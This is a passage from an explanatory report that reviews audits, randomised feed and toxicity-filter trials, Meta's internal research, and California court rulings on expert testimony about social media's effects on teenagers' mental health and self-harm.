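The most direct measurement comes from the second half of Amnesty's French study. Researchers took the viewing history of one manually run account and had new accounts replay its first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos, each for the same length of time. They then collected about 200 further recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that the test itself would not influence the recommendations. When rewatched sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, the figure was 16%.

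On this measure, TikTok more than doubled the share of sad videos. But the original account had rewatched only videos about sadness or mental health, so a feed of nothing but those videos could also count as matching its preferences. By that standard, 16% is low. A chronological feed would be a third comparison, but TikTok hardly has one.

In the same test, accounts that had watched more videos about self-harm and suicidal thoughts also received more of them, but TikTok personalised less strongly than it did for sadness. Moderators may be removing some of the worst videos before the algorithm can recommend them, since several videos in the original history had disappeared by the time researchers replayed it. The test used only 12 accounts, so the difference needs checking on a larger scale.

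The same mechanism applies to interests unrelated to distress. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) tested accounts interested in gaming or food, and Jamie and colleagues cite it as showing that TikTok can narrow a feed within the first 200 videos. An algorithm with no special rules for depression will therefore treat it like any other topic. In Jamie and colleagues' own audit, an account's first-day searches hardly affected how many mental health videos it later received, but how long it watched them made a large difference. Accounts that had searched for help and accounts that had expressed distress both ended up with feeds of about 45% mental health videos.

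It is debatable whether watching a video for 25 seconds longer counts as choosing more of the same, because people also stop at things that frighten them. TikTok's "Not Interested" button lets users state a preference directly, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that some users say it doesn't stop the recommendations. Instagram's newer version also lets users ask for more of something. The Molly Rose Foundation found that its test account, posing as a 15-year-old, could mark a post about suicide as interesting, and Instagram then said it would show more like it for 30 days.

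*AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users' viewing records in which TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of videos, with likes and follows having the strongest effect. People in low spirits may seek out bleak material without an algorithm recommending it. Shryock (2024), in *Poor mental health can be driven by online browsing choices*, describes a University College London study of web browsing, which found that negative content worsened people's mental health and that poor mental health led them to more of it. A recommender algorithm can speed up that cycle.

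Even an audit that separated the two perfectly would show only what the feed delivers, because a test account has no mood to measure. To learn how a feed affects its users, researchers have to change it for real people and compare them with others whose feeds stay the same.

### Experiments with the order of posts

The best-known experiments of this kind ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, as part of the same project as the large deactivation trials. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied more than 20,000 people on each platform, giving some a time-ordered feed for three months while the rest kept the ranked one. People with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The main outcomes were political,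 so the trial is not a test of mental health. If a similar trial found that people on a time-ordered feed became happier, the cause might be the different posts or less time on the platforms.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for several hundred users with the posts the same people would have seen in time order. The users rated both sets. The ranked feed had more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it contained. This shows that an algorithm built on engagement can choose posts that people would not choose for themselves. But the researchers measured reactions to individual posts, and a post that irritates someone for a minute may have no effect on their anxiety a month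 later.

Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned American users of X to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, but people who moved the other way did not change back. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Similarly, if a ranked feed had led a teenager to follow accounts devoted to self-harm, a trial that turned it off for a month might find no benefit because she would still be following them.

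Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The prosocial ranking challenge*, tested alternative rankings meant to reduce political polarisation without reducing engagement. The study shows that outside researchers can test new ranking rules without a platform's help, but polarisation is not a measure of mental health.

One study of a ranking change did look at mental health, though it was not a trial. *The dark side of social media* (Mandile, 2025) concluded that Instagram's 2016 switch from a time-ordered feed to a ranked one increased depression and anxiety among adolescents. This is the most direct evidence that a recommender algorithm, as distinct from a platform, can do harm. The finding needs support from other studies because Instagram changed the feed for its users generally, so any comparison has to be with people whom the change affected less. Instagram also launched Stories, posts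 that disappear after a day, in the same year, and a study of this kind has to separate the effects of the two changes.

### A trial that hid toxic posts

Another kind of experiment leaves the ranking alone but removes some of the posts it has chosen. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,394 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Participants installed a browser extension that scored every post and comment for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a conversation. Each score estimated the share of readers who would call the text toxic. Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped fund the study, made the scoring tool. When the extension hid a post, the next one moved up, leaving no visible gap.

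The researchers divided participants at random into four groups:

| Group | Share of participants | What the extension hid |
|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 20% | Nothing |
| Random hiding | 20% | A similar proportion of posts, chosen at random |
| Toxic posts | 30% | Anything that at least a third of readers would call toxic |
| Toxic and alienating posts | 30% | The same, plus posts that treated others as inferior or less than human |

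The random-hiding group is the most useful part of the design. People who lost toxic posts might feel worse because their feed was shorter or because conversations no longer made sense, but both problems would also affect people who lost posts at random. A difference between the random group and the groups that lost toxic posts therefore suggests that the toxicity itself had an effect.

Participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety (GAD-7) and depression (PHQ-8) before the trial and six weeks later. Half of them ran the extension during the 2024 presidential campaign or in 2025 but were not included in the final analysis, which covers the 664 who completed the second survey and whose extension recorded some activity. Attrition did not differ between the groups. In the groups whose feeds had toxic posts removed, toxic content fell from about 7.8% of what people saw to almost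 nothing.

Their symptoms rose by 0.15σ compared with the two control groups (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25), more than twice the benefit from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. Anxiety rose by 0.13σ and depression by 0.16σ. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12.1 percentage points, from a starting level of about 31% in the whole sample.

That last figure is probably too high. If symptoms follow a bell curve and everyone's rise by 0.15 standard deviations, the share above such a cutoff should rise by only about five points, from 31% to 36%. The effect may have mainly affected people near the cutoff, but chance can easily exaggerate a result in a sample of this size.

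People who had random posts hidden did not get worse. Their symptoms were 0.08σ lower than those of people with untouched feeds, a difference well within the range of chance. This rules out most of the worry that disrupting feeds caused the harm. The groups that lost toxic posts did 0.20σ worse than the random group, but subtracting the 0.08σ suggests they did only about 0.12σ worse than people with untouched feeds. The effect is uncertain because part of the headline result comes from the slight improvement in the random group.

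The trial has a clear advantage over deactivation trials, where everyone knows whether they have quit. People whose feeds had toxic posts removed were no more likely than the others to say that their social media experience had changed, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result. Their symptoms were still 0.13σ higher than the others' at twelve weeks, though fewer people answered that survey.

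### Why removing bad posts need not help

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier. Loneliness rose by 0.34σ in the groups whose feeds had toxic posts removed, the largest change among the study's secondary measures. They suggest that a rude post can also be a friend complaining about work or someone defending a cause the reader shares, so hiding it removes a sign that other people are present and care about the same things. People may also feel better about themselves when others behave badly. Participants in these groups did rate themselves less favourably, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

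Other patterns in the data fit this explanation. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary personal accounts than from celebrities and organisations. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where users follow topics more than friends. Democrats and Republicans did worse, while independents hardly changed. Toxic political posts that clearly favoured one side usually favoured the reader's own.

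The loneliness explanation is plausible but not established. The researchers added the loneliness question too late for the first wave to answer it before the trial, so the estimate rests on about 170 people. They also measured loneliness and symptoms in the same survey, so the data cannot show which changed first. Losing friends' posts doesn't seem to explain the effect by itself, because people in the random-hiding group lost them too without becoming more depressed. If loneliness is the reason, hostile posts must relieve it in a way that ordinary posts do not.

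The researchers found that seeing toxic posts did not harm their participants' mental health over a few weeks. They conclude that seeing such posts is not a source of social media's harm to mental health, but 664 people are too few to support so general a claim. The participants' average age was 41 and they browsed on computers, so the results are weak evidence about 14-year-olds on phones. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not measure the effects on the targets of abuse.

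Toxic posts also differ from the content in the audits. A toxicity filter would probably leave alone a post in which a girl quietly describes wanting to disappear, because it is neither rude nor disrespectful. The trial therefore doesn't show that removing self-harm posts would make teenagers feel worse. It does undermine the assumption that removing unpleasant posts must make people feel better, which claims about harmful content can easily rest on. People with experience of self-harm report both harm and support from self-harm posts, so removing them could help some people and isolate others, and an average across both groups might show no effect.

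Companies may have their own reason to keep such posts. In an earlier trial of the same kind, hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks led people to spend less time on the platforms and see fewer advertisements (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*). Breaks from social media tend to improve mood slightly, so spending less time there might also help. The 2026 trial did not measure engagement, but if its participants also spent less time online, whatever they lost with the toxic posts outweighed that benefit.

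### The missing measure of self-harm

No published experiment on ranking or filtering appears to have measured self-harm. One obstacle is sample size, as it is for deactivation trials. If 1% of people attempt suicide in a year, the expected number of attempts among the 664 participants over six weeks is less than one. Self-harm without suicidal intent is more common, especially among teenagers, so a trial of it could be smaller, but the feed experiments so far have mostly recruited adults.

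Ethics also limits what these experiments can measure. The usual depression questionnaire has nine questions, and the ninth asks about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues left it out for ethical reasons and used the other eight. Researchers who ask that question online have to decide what to do when someone says yes, and they may not be able to reach that person quickly. But without it, the trial could not show whether thoughts of self-harm rose along with the clear rise it found in depression.

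Researchers can't ethically add self-harm posts to a teenager's feed, but they can remove them from some feeds and leave others unchanged, since nobody would see more of the posts than they otherwise would. Such a trial would test the effect of the posts. To test the effect of the ranking, researchers would have to keep the posts available and change only how strongly the algorithm responds when a user lingers on them. An outside team can attempt this on a computer with a browser extension, but teenagers mostly use phones, where the companies control the app.

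## The companies' own research

Social media companies can study their users without browser extensions or paid volunteers. Their servers record which posts each person saw, in what order and for how long. They can also change the feed for a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a legal brief by American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, describes how detailed the records are. For example, Meta's software ranks posts on Instagram's Explore page using the time the user has spent there over the past 84 days. If a company also asks users about their mood, it can study two of the three links at once.

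Some of this research is public because of a leak and a series of lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and Congress. Families, school districts and states have since obtained more through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. Most of the public documents concern Meta. In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Haidt and Rausch announce a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies.

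### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to measure the effect of its apps on people's lives, including their well-being. They planned to ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while another group used them as usual. The survey firm Nielsen would help collect questionnaires and data from participants' phones, and Meta would add its own usage records. In documents that the brief quotes, the researchers called the experiment "one of our first causal approaches" and judged its design better than those of outside studies.

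In the team's initial pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging themselves against others), according to slides from September 2020. Meta then ended the project without publishing the result.

The school districts argue that Meta buried evidence of harm, and say it justified doing so internally by claiming that negative media coverage had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, questioned whether the coverage could explain the whole effect, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison. A third employee worried that, if the results leaked, Meta would look like "tobacco companies doing research and knowing cigs were bad."

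Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (The Jakarta Post, *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram*, 2025). He said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left, which shows nothing about the platform's actual effect (Firstpost, *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down*, 2025).

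Meta's internal and public explanations are therefore much the same, and the dispute is over whether that was the real reason. The objection is reasonable, since it applies to every trial in which people know they have quit. But people harmed by Facebook are also more likely to believe that it is bad for them, so if quitting helped people with this belief more, either their expectations or real harm could be the cause. Meta was better placed than anyone to separate the two, for instance by changing people's feeds without drawing attention to it.

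The brief doesn't give the pilot's number of participants, their ages, the effect sizes or the margin of error. If the pilot had 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, several times as large as those in the large published trials. The brief also doesn't make clear whether the pilot assigned people at random, as the full study would have done. Reuters first reported that the result covered Instagram as well as Facebook, but its later version, which GDN Online republished as *US court alleges Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm*, mentions only Facebook, as the brief does.

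The finding Meta withheld was probably not new. The midterm trial had already found a small benefit from leaving Facebook, and Meta was helping with the larger trials of autumn 2020, whose publication it could not block. Its involvement suggests that it was not trying to suppress all research of this kind. Project Mercury adds little to what those trials show about mood, but it is strong evidence of what Meta's staff had been told by 2020.

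In December 2020, Meta answered questions from US senators about whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls went together with more signs of depression or anxiety. It answered "No" to both. The school districts call this a lie. The Mercury pilot doesn't directly contradict Meta's answer, because it studied Facebook users in general and its results may not apply to teenage girls. The stronger objection is that Meta could have found out, since in 2018 it had matched a survey of 20,000 American Facebook users to their activity over the previous month.

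### Body image and the 2021 leak

The best-known leaked documents are surveys and interviews about how Instagram makes teenagers feel. On one slide, Meta's researchers wrote that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", a finding the brief attributes to a survey of 22,410 users. Another presentation gives a more precise version: 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

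The two statements are easy to confuse but can imply very different numbers. If 400 of 1,000 girls feel bad about their bodies, and 32% of those 400 say Instagram makes it worse, that is 128 girls, or about 13% of the whole group.

The same problem affects a survey of 2,503 users aged 13 to 17. One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The researchers also asked teenagers who had experienced particular feelings whether those feelings had started on Instagram:

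| Feeling | Share of those who had it who said it started on Instagram |
|---|---|
| Not attractive | 41% |
| Needing to create a perfect image | 39% |
| Not good enough | 24% |
| Alone or lonely | 21% |
| Down, sad or depressed | 10% |
| Wanting to hurt themselves | 9% |
| Wanting to kill themselves | 6% |

If one in ten of the 2,503 had felt suicidal, the last row would represent about 15 people. That would still be a serious finding for an app with many millions of teenage users, but an estimate based on 15 people is imprecise. The answers are also opinions about causes, like those in the academic surveys of people who had seen self-harm posts. The pattern does make sense, because respondents linked Instagram most often to feelings about appearance and least often to suicidal thoughts, which have many other causes.

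Meta replied in 2021 that the newspaper had left out the favourable answers. Among girls who struggled with problems such as loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse, except on body image. The company also released the slides with notes that played down their conclusions. According to the brief, the researchers who wrote the slides were angry, and one said the notes made it sound as if she had been "just guessing." Another treated causation and responsibility as separate questions, writing that she understood why Meta had to "defend against the causal claim externally" but not why it wouldn't take responsibility for users' bad experiences.

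### Surveys of bad experiences

Other surveys asked users what they had encountered. In May and October 2019, Meta surveyed 30,000 Instagram users about 18 kinds of problem, and teenagers reported significantly more negative experiences than adults in 11 of them. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, became the best-known advocate of such surveys. In 2021 he took the results of that year's survey to Meta's leaders, and in 2023 he testified about them to the Senate.

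About 8% of users aged 13 to 15 said in that survey that they had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram. Shepparton News reported the figure from a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Stone stressed that the survey was based on users' reports, not a review of the posts.

Users may well misjudge what they have seen, but a review of posts can mislead too. Meta's public reports usually give views of harmful posts as a share of all views, and many people can see such posts even when that share is tiny. If one view in 10,000 shows self-harm and a teenager sees 100 posts a day, the teenager has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one such post in a week (1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰). A company figure of 0.01% and a survey figure of 7% could therefore both be accurate. The survey figure is more useful to a parent or regulator, though surveys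 like this don't show how the post reached the user.

### Hiding the number of likes

In Project Daisy, which began in 2019, Meta also tested hiding the number of likes on other people's posts. The Shorenstein Center at Harvard says the aim was to relieve teenagers' stress about how many likes they received. Meta's documents suggest that the company also hoped to improve its reputation.

Meta's experiment with hiding like counts was a better test than a survey, because Meta could compare users who saw the counts with users who didn't. The *Wall Street Journal* reported from the leaked files that overall measures of well-being did not change. Meta still gave everyone the option of hiding like counts in 2021. Teenagers had told Meta's researchers that likes made them anxious, so the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on users' own explanations. It doesn't show that like counts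 are harmless, since users who can't see them still know that friends are counting, and a short test may miss a gradual effect. But lawyers for the school districts have little reason to cite the experiment, because it didn't find that this design feature caused harm.

### What unhappy teenagers saw

A later Meta study connected teenagers' feelings to the posts in their feeds, which few outside researchers can do. Reuters obtained a summary in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle republished its report as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. It then examined by hand a sample of the posts each had seen over three months.

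| Posts teenagers saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The other 926 |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All potentially sensitive types, including violence and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

"Eating disorder adjacent" posts prominently showed certain body parts, included judgments about body types or dealt with disordered eating. Instagram allowed them, although Meta's advisers wanted teenagers to see fewer. The 223 teenagers made up 19% of the sample but saw 43% of these posts, assuming both groups saw about the same number of posts in total per person.

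The researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, because teenagers who felt bad about themselves might have been seeking out such posts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust and concluded that Instagram was profiling vulnerable teenagers and feeding them more harmful content. Her view of the method is easier to support than her conclusion. Recommendations probably contributed to the difference, but the reported figures don't separate recommended posts from those of accounts the teenagers had chosen to follow. Meta has the records to separate them, and to check whether the posts increased before or after a teenager began to feel worse.

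The study also found that Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts, largely because Meta had built them to catch violations of its rules. A review that relied on those tools would have found almost none of them, which weakens Stone's earlier contrast between surveys and reviews. Stone said the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 the company had halved the age-restricted content teenagers see on Instagram.

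### Evidence about ranking

The companies' internal documents are more informative about the algorithm than most academic studies of mental health. According to one document quoted in the brief, Facebook's switch to a ranked feed made users spend 40% more time in the app each day. The 2020 experiment with time-ordered feeds also suggests that ranking increases time spent.

The brief also explains how a feed can become bleak without breaking any rule. Meta's software scores each post separately, so it cannot detect that a post about dieting, which may be harmless alone, is the thirtieth in a row. Meta's expert witness on algorithms agreed that such posts could be harmful in combination and that moderating them one by one could not solve the problem. Other companies, including Baidu and Alibaba, have used listwise optimisation, which scores a group of posts together.

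One internal presentation reported that posts about suicide and self-injury were more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. An employee wrote that ranking posts to increase the number of visits "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers." But teenagers may also search for such posts more often, or have more friends who write them, so the comparison between age groups doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

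Meta also let engineers make ranking changes that worsened a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for users in general. The school districts consider this shocking, and Meta's expert conceded that the higher limit might protect teenagers less than it should. There may be an innocent reason for it, since results for a smaller group vary more by chance and a stricter limit would block more harmless changes. Either way, Meta was measuring how each change to its algorithm affected teenagers' exposure, which outside audits can only approximate.

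### Knowing of a risk and causing a harm

A company's belief that its product is harmful can show that the company should have warned people or that it misled them, and lawyers have used these documents before juries for both purposes. But employees can be wrong about whether a product is harmful, so the claim that it did harm needs separate evidence.

Much of what Meta's staff wrote was opinion or second-hand. *‘We’re basically pushers’* (The Markup, 2026) takes its title from an exchange in which a Meta researcher called Instagram a drug and said users could no longer feel reward, but the researcher had not measured anyone's brain. In other documents, staff cited "external research" that points to a link between comparing appearances and eating disorders. Those documents show that Meta had read the academic studies, but treating them as further evidence of causation would count the same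 studies twice.

The internal evidence on self-harm is even weaker. The school districts cite a diagram of how social media use might lead to self-harm, and a 2022 survey of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians. Over 30% of the clinicians believed that social media had played a negative role in suicidal behaviour and self-injury. Clinicians know their patients well, but they rarely meet teenagers who use Instagram without coming to harm.

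Some documents do show a gap between what Meta knew and what it published. In the 2018 survey, 3.1% of users had severe "problematic use" and 55% had a mild form, but Meta publicly gave 3.1% as the upper bound. A year later, a survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, found that 12.5% had both frequent guilt or loss of control and frequent damage to sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. The true rate depends on the definition, but Meta knew about the 55%, so calling 3.1% a maximum was misleading whether or not Facebook caused the problems.

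All the internal research that has become public has been selected in some way. If a company runs 200 experiments on changes that do no harm, about five will show a statistically significant worsening by chance, and opposing lawyers who search the files will find those five. Meta can also influence what comes out by withholding documents as confidential communications with its lawyers. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review its confidentiality claims on 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

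Documents that became public the following month suggest that Meta's lawyers also influenced which studies the company ran. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes researchers who complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" a long-term study of teenagers that Meta was running with the University of Chicago. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a version that covered only positive outcomes. The study went ahead in 2023 with 4,000 American teenagers, and in its early results 28% reported difficulty controlling their Instagram use. Meta had not published these results when the school districts filed their brief.

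The same files describe a plan to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt. The plan doesn't discredit the researchers who disagree with him. Odgers says Meta has never approached her to influence what she says, and Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to her in the meeting notes.

If Meta's lawyers discouraged long studies because they feared the findings, the lack of such studies doesn't show that Instagram is safe. It doesn't show that Instagram is harmful either, since lawyers may fear a study that could find harm or no harm. Meta now runs a pilot that gives outside researchers some Instagram data on the well-being of teenagers and young adults (Meta, *Other research tools and data catalogue*). The company doesn't choose the researchers or their questions.

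## How judges decide whether the science may reach a jury

In American courts, a judge decides whether a scientist's opinion is reliable enough for a jury to hear, a task lawyers call gatekeeping. Gatekeeping matters most for general causation, because the same few experts support thousands of claims. If a judge excludes all of those experts, most of the claims end without a trial.

Two judges in California oversee most of the lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court has the state cases, brought by young users and their parents. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, has the federal cases, whose claimants include school districts and states. Both have admitted much of the claimants' expert evidence. But Gonzalez Rogers also ruled that school districts could not base their claims on the recommender algorithm, for a legal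 reason unrelated to the strength of the science.

### The California rule and the federal rule

California's test comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which the state Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert's estimate of a dental implant company's lost profits. Judges must exclude an opinion if it is speculative, if the expert's sources do not support it, or if it relies on sources that experts in the field could not reasonably use. Judges may not choose between competing experts or settle scientific disputes. The aim is to exclude only opinions that are "clearly invalid and unreliable."

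Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as the US Supreme Court interpreted it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The judge examines the expert's method, for example whether other scientists can test it and whether they accept it. An amendment in December 2023 clarified that the side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. The committee that drafted the amendment wrote that many judges had wrongly left these questions to juries. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony.

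Under either rule, a judge who admits an opinion has decided only that an expert could reach it by acceptable methods, not that it is correct. Jurors often hear two admitted experts who contradict each other, and at least one of them must be wrong.

### What an expert may infer from inconclusive data

In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* ruling of 22 September 2025, Judge Kuhl considered the companies' request to exclude eleven general-causation experts, and she admitted ten. The eleven included Jean Twenge, whose reanalysis of the large teenage surveys found stronger associations than Orben and Przybylski had. Kuhl relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a California appeals court considered how far an expert may go beyond the published evidence.

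Garner's father had worked around diesel exhaust and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. The trial judge excluded Garner's three experts because no study had linked exhaust to that particular cancer. One of them had calculated that exposure at the father's level would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people, and concluded that the exposure was probably a cause of his lymphoma.

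The appeals court reversed the decision, holding that an expert does not need a published study that reaches the same conclusion. It reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not be barred from court because the research is incomplete. Population studies show only associations, and inferring a cause from them always takes judgment. A qualified expert who uses accepted methods may therefore reach a causal conclusion "even if the data itself is inconclusive." The court also let the expert disagree with the International Agency for Research on Cancer, whose review seemed to disclaim the link.

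This approach requires far less of an expert than a calculation from relative risk would. About 2% of Americans, or 20,000 in a million, develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at some point. Even if all 3,875 extra cancers were lymphomas, the formula 1 − 1/RR would give a probability of causation of only about 16%. That figure is a lower bound, not an estimate, but an expert who relied on the formula alone could not have reached "more likely than not".

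The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), another California appeal, about whether a diabetes drug caused heart failure. A large randomised trial had unexpectedly found more hospital admissions for heart failure among people taking the drug. The trial's researchers warned that this might be a false positive because they had tested so many outcomes. The claimant's expert relied on that one finding, although he admitted it could be due to chance. He left out observational studies that found no link and used animal studies he was not qualified to assess. The appeals court found faults in his handling of six of the nine Bradford Hill criteria and upheld his exclusion.

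Kuhl decided that the companies had not shown faults of that kind in the social media experts' work. Unlike the expert in *Onglyza*, these experts had reviewed many studies of several types. They also differ from the expert in *Garner*, who was filling a gap where few studies existed. Hundreds of studies of social media have reached conflicting results, so an expert who infers causation from them is taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

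### Separating the design from the posts

The companies' broadest objection was based on Section 230, under which they are not liable for other users' posts. They argued that none of the experts could say how much harm came from a platform's design and how much from those posts, and that jurors could not be expected to separate the two if the experts could not.

Kuhl answered that Section 230 protects a company's decisions about what to publish but not its negligence in designing or running a platform. A company can be liable if its design was a substantial factor in an injury, even if the injury would not have happened without the posts. A general-causation expert has to say only that the design can cause harm, even if other things can too. Jurors divide one person's distress among its causes, as they already do in other cases. Kuhl gave the example of an employee who becomes depressed after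 an unlawful dismissal while also going through a divorce.

Her legal reasoning is stronger than the scientific point she added to it. Many of the studies had found harm regardless of what participants were viewing, and she took this as a sign that "the harms are content neutral" and came from the design. But most of those studies neither recorded what people saw nor held it constant, so they can't show that the content was harmless.

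To isolate the effect of a design feature, researchers have to show two groups the same posts and vary the feature. The companies' lawyers asked one of the experts, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, to name such a study, and she could not name one offhand, explaining that content and features are intertwined. A few experiments come close. Meta's test hid like counts without changing the posts, and it found no change in overall well-being. The 2020 trials of time-ordered feeds changed the ranking but mainly measured political attitudes.

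Section 230 keeps harm from posts out of the legal claim. This also matters more for self-harm than for other harms, because the studies that come closest to linking social media directly with self-harm are surveys of people who saw posts about it.

### Pooling disorders and platforms

The researcher Gary Goldfield reviewed five years of meta-analyses and applied Hill's criteria to them. He concluded that the platforms cause problematic use and contribute to other mental health harms among young people. The companies objected that he had run one analysis for many conditions at once, which lawyers call a "transdiagnostic" analysis. They cited *In re Acetaminophen*, in which Judge Cote had criticised that approach.

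The families in that case blamed the painkiller acetaminophen, taken during pregnancy, for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. Their experts had grouped the two conditions with other developmental disorders, and Cote found that this obscured the question of cause. Kuhl thought the Los Angeles litigation was different because the acetaminophen families sought compensation for two distinct diagnoses that few studies had connected with the drug, while the young people suing the social media companies alleged a wide range of emotional harm. Cote had also found many other faults in the expert's analysis.

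Kuhl's distinction works well for a claimant with depression and anxiety, which often occur together and which researchers often measure together, but less well for self-harm. Trials in which people leave Facebook support a small effect on depression, but none was large enough to measure suicide attempts. An opinion that social media causes "mental health harms", without separating them, can therefore give jurors the impression that scientists have studied self-harm as thoroughly as depression.

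Goldfield also treated all the platforms alike. Kuhl held that the companies had not shown the platforms to be so different that a joint analysis was unreliable, and had given her no evidence of which features each one had at various times. She compared this to a case in which an expert had analysed table saws in general, not the defendant's model. The companies could question Goldfield about it at trial. Snap's objection looks stronger after the 100-day study of adolescents, in which Snapchat had no negative effects but the other platforms that were both studied and named in the lawsuits did. Kuhl also accepted that a claimant against YouTube would have to show harm from its social media features, not from watching its videos. These are hard to separate because YouTube chooses many of the videos people watch.

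The companies also complained that Goldfield's review omitted a report by the National Academies, a US scientific body. The report concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Goldfield testified that he had read the report and disagreed with it. He had also not carried out a Bradford Hill analysis since graduate school. Kuhl did not exclude his testimony on either ground.

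### What the experts may not say

Kuhl did bar the experts from giving opinions about the companies' intentions, a limit that Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* describes as applying to all of them. Goldfield, for example, may discuss Meta's internal documents and explain that they are consistent with his conclusions, but he may not tell jurors what the company "knew or should have known."

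Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, may testify that endless scrolling, likes and notifications encourage excessive use, because he spent years testing such features. He may not testify that excessive use leads to depression or self-harm, since he has no training in mental health. Kuhl excluded only one expert altogether, Lotte Rubaek, whom *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) describes as a Danish clinical psychologist.

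The companies also objected to the word "addiction". Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, lists social media addiction. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford, identifies it by loss of control, compulsion, craving and continued use despite the consequences. The companies argued that these criteria could make almost any pleasure an addiction, including watching outtakes from *American Idol*. Kuhl accepted Lembke's list as shorthand for the criteria that the DSM-5 applies to drugs and alcohol, and left the companies' remaining objections to cross-examination.

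She took the same approach to weak studies. Drew Cingel, who studies young people and the media, cited a study of Icelandic adolescents that cautioned that the link might not be causal and might be too small to matter clinically. Kuhl allowed this because he used the study as one of many that pointed the same way. Such agreement is evidence, but as Hill warned, studies can agree because they share the same flaws.

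Bagot defended her use of such surveys by arguing that nobody can run a double-blind trial of social media, in which neither participants nor researchers know who has been exposed. That is true of trials in which people quit a platform, but less true of trials that change what appears in a feed. In the 2026 trial of the toxicity filter, people who had toxic posts filtered from their feeds were no more likely than others to notice a change.

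### The algorithm in federal court

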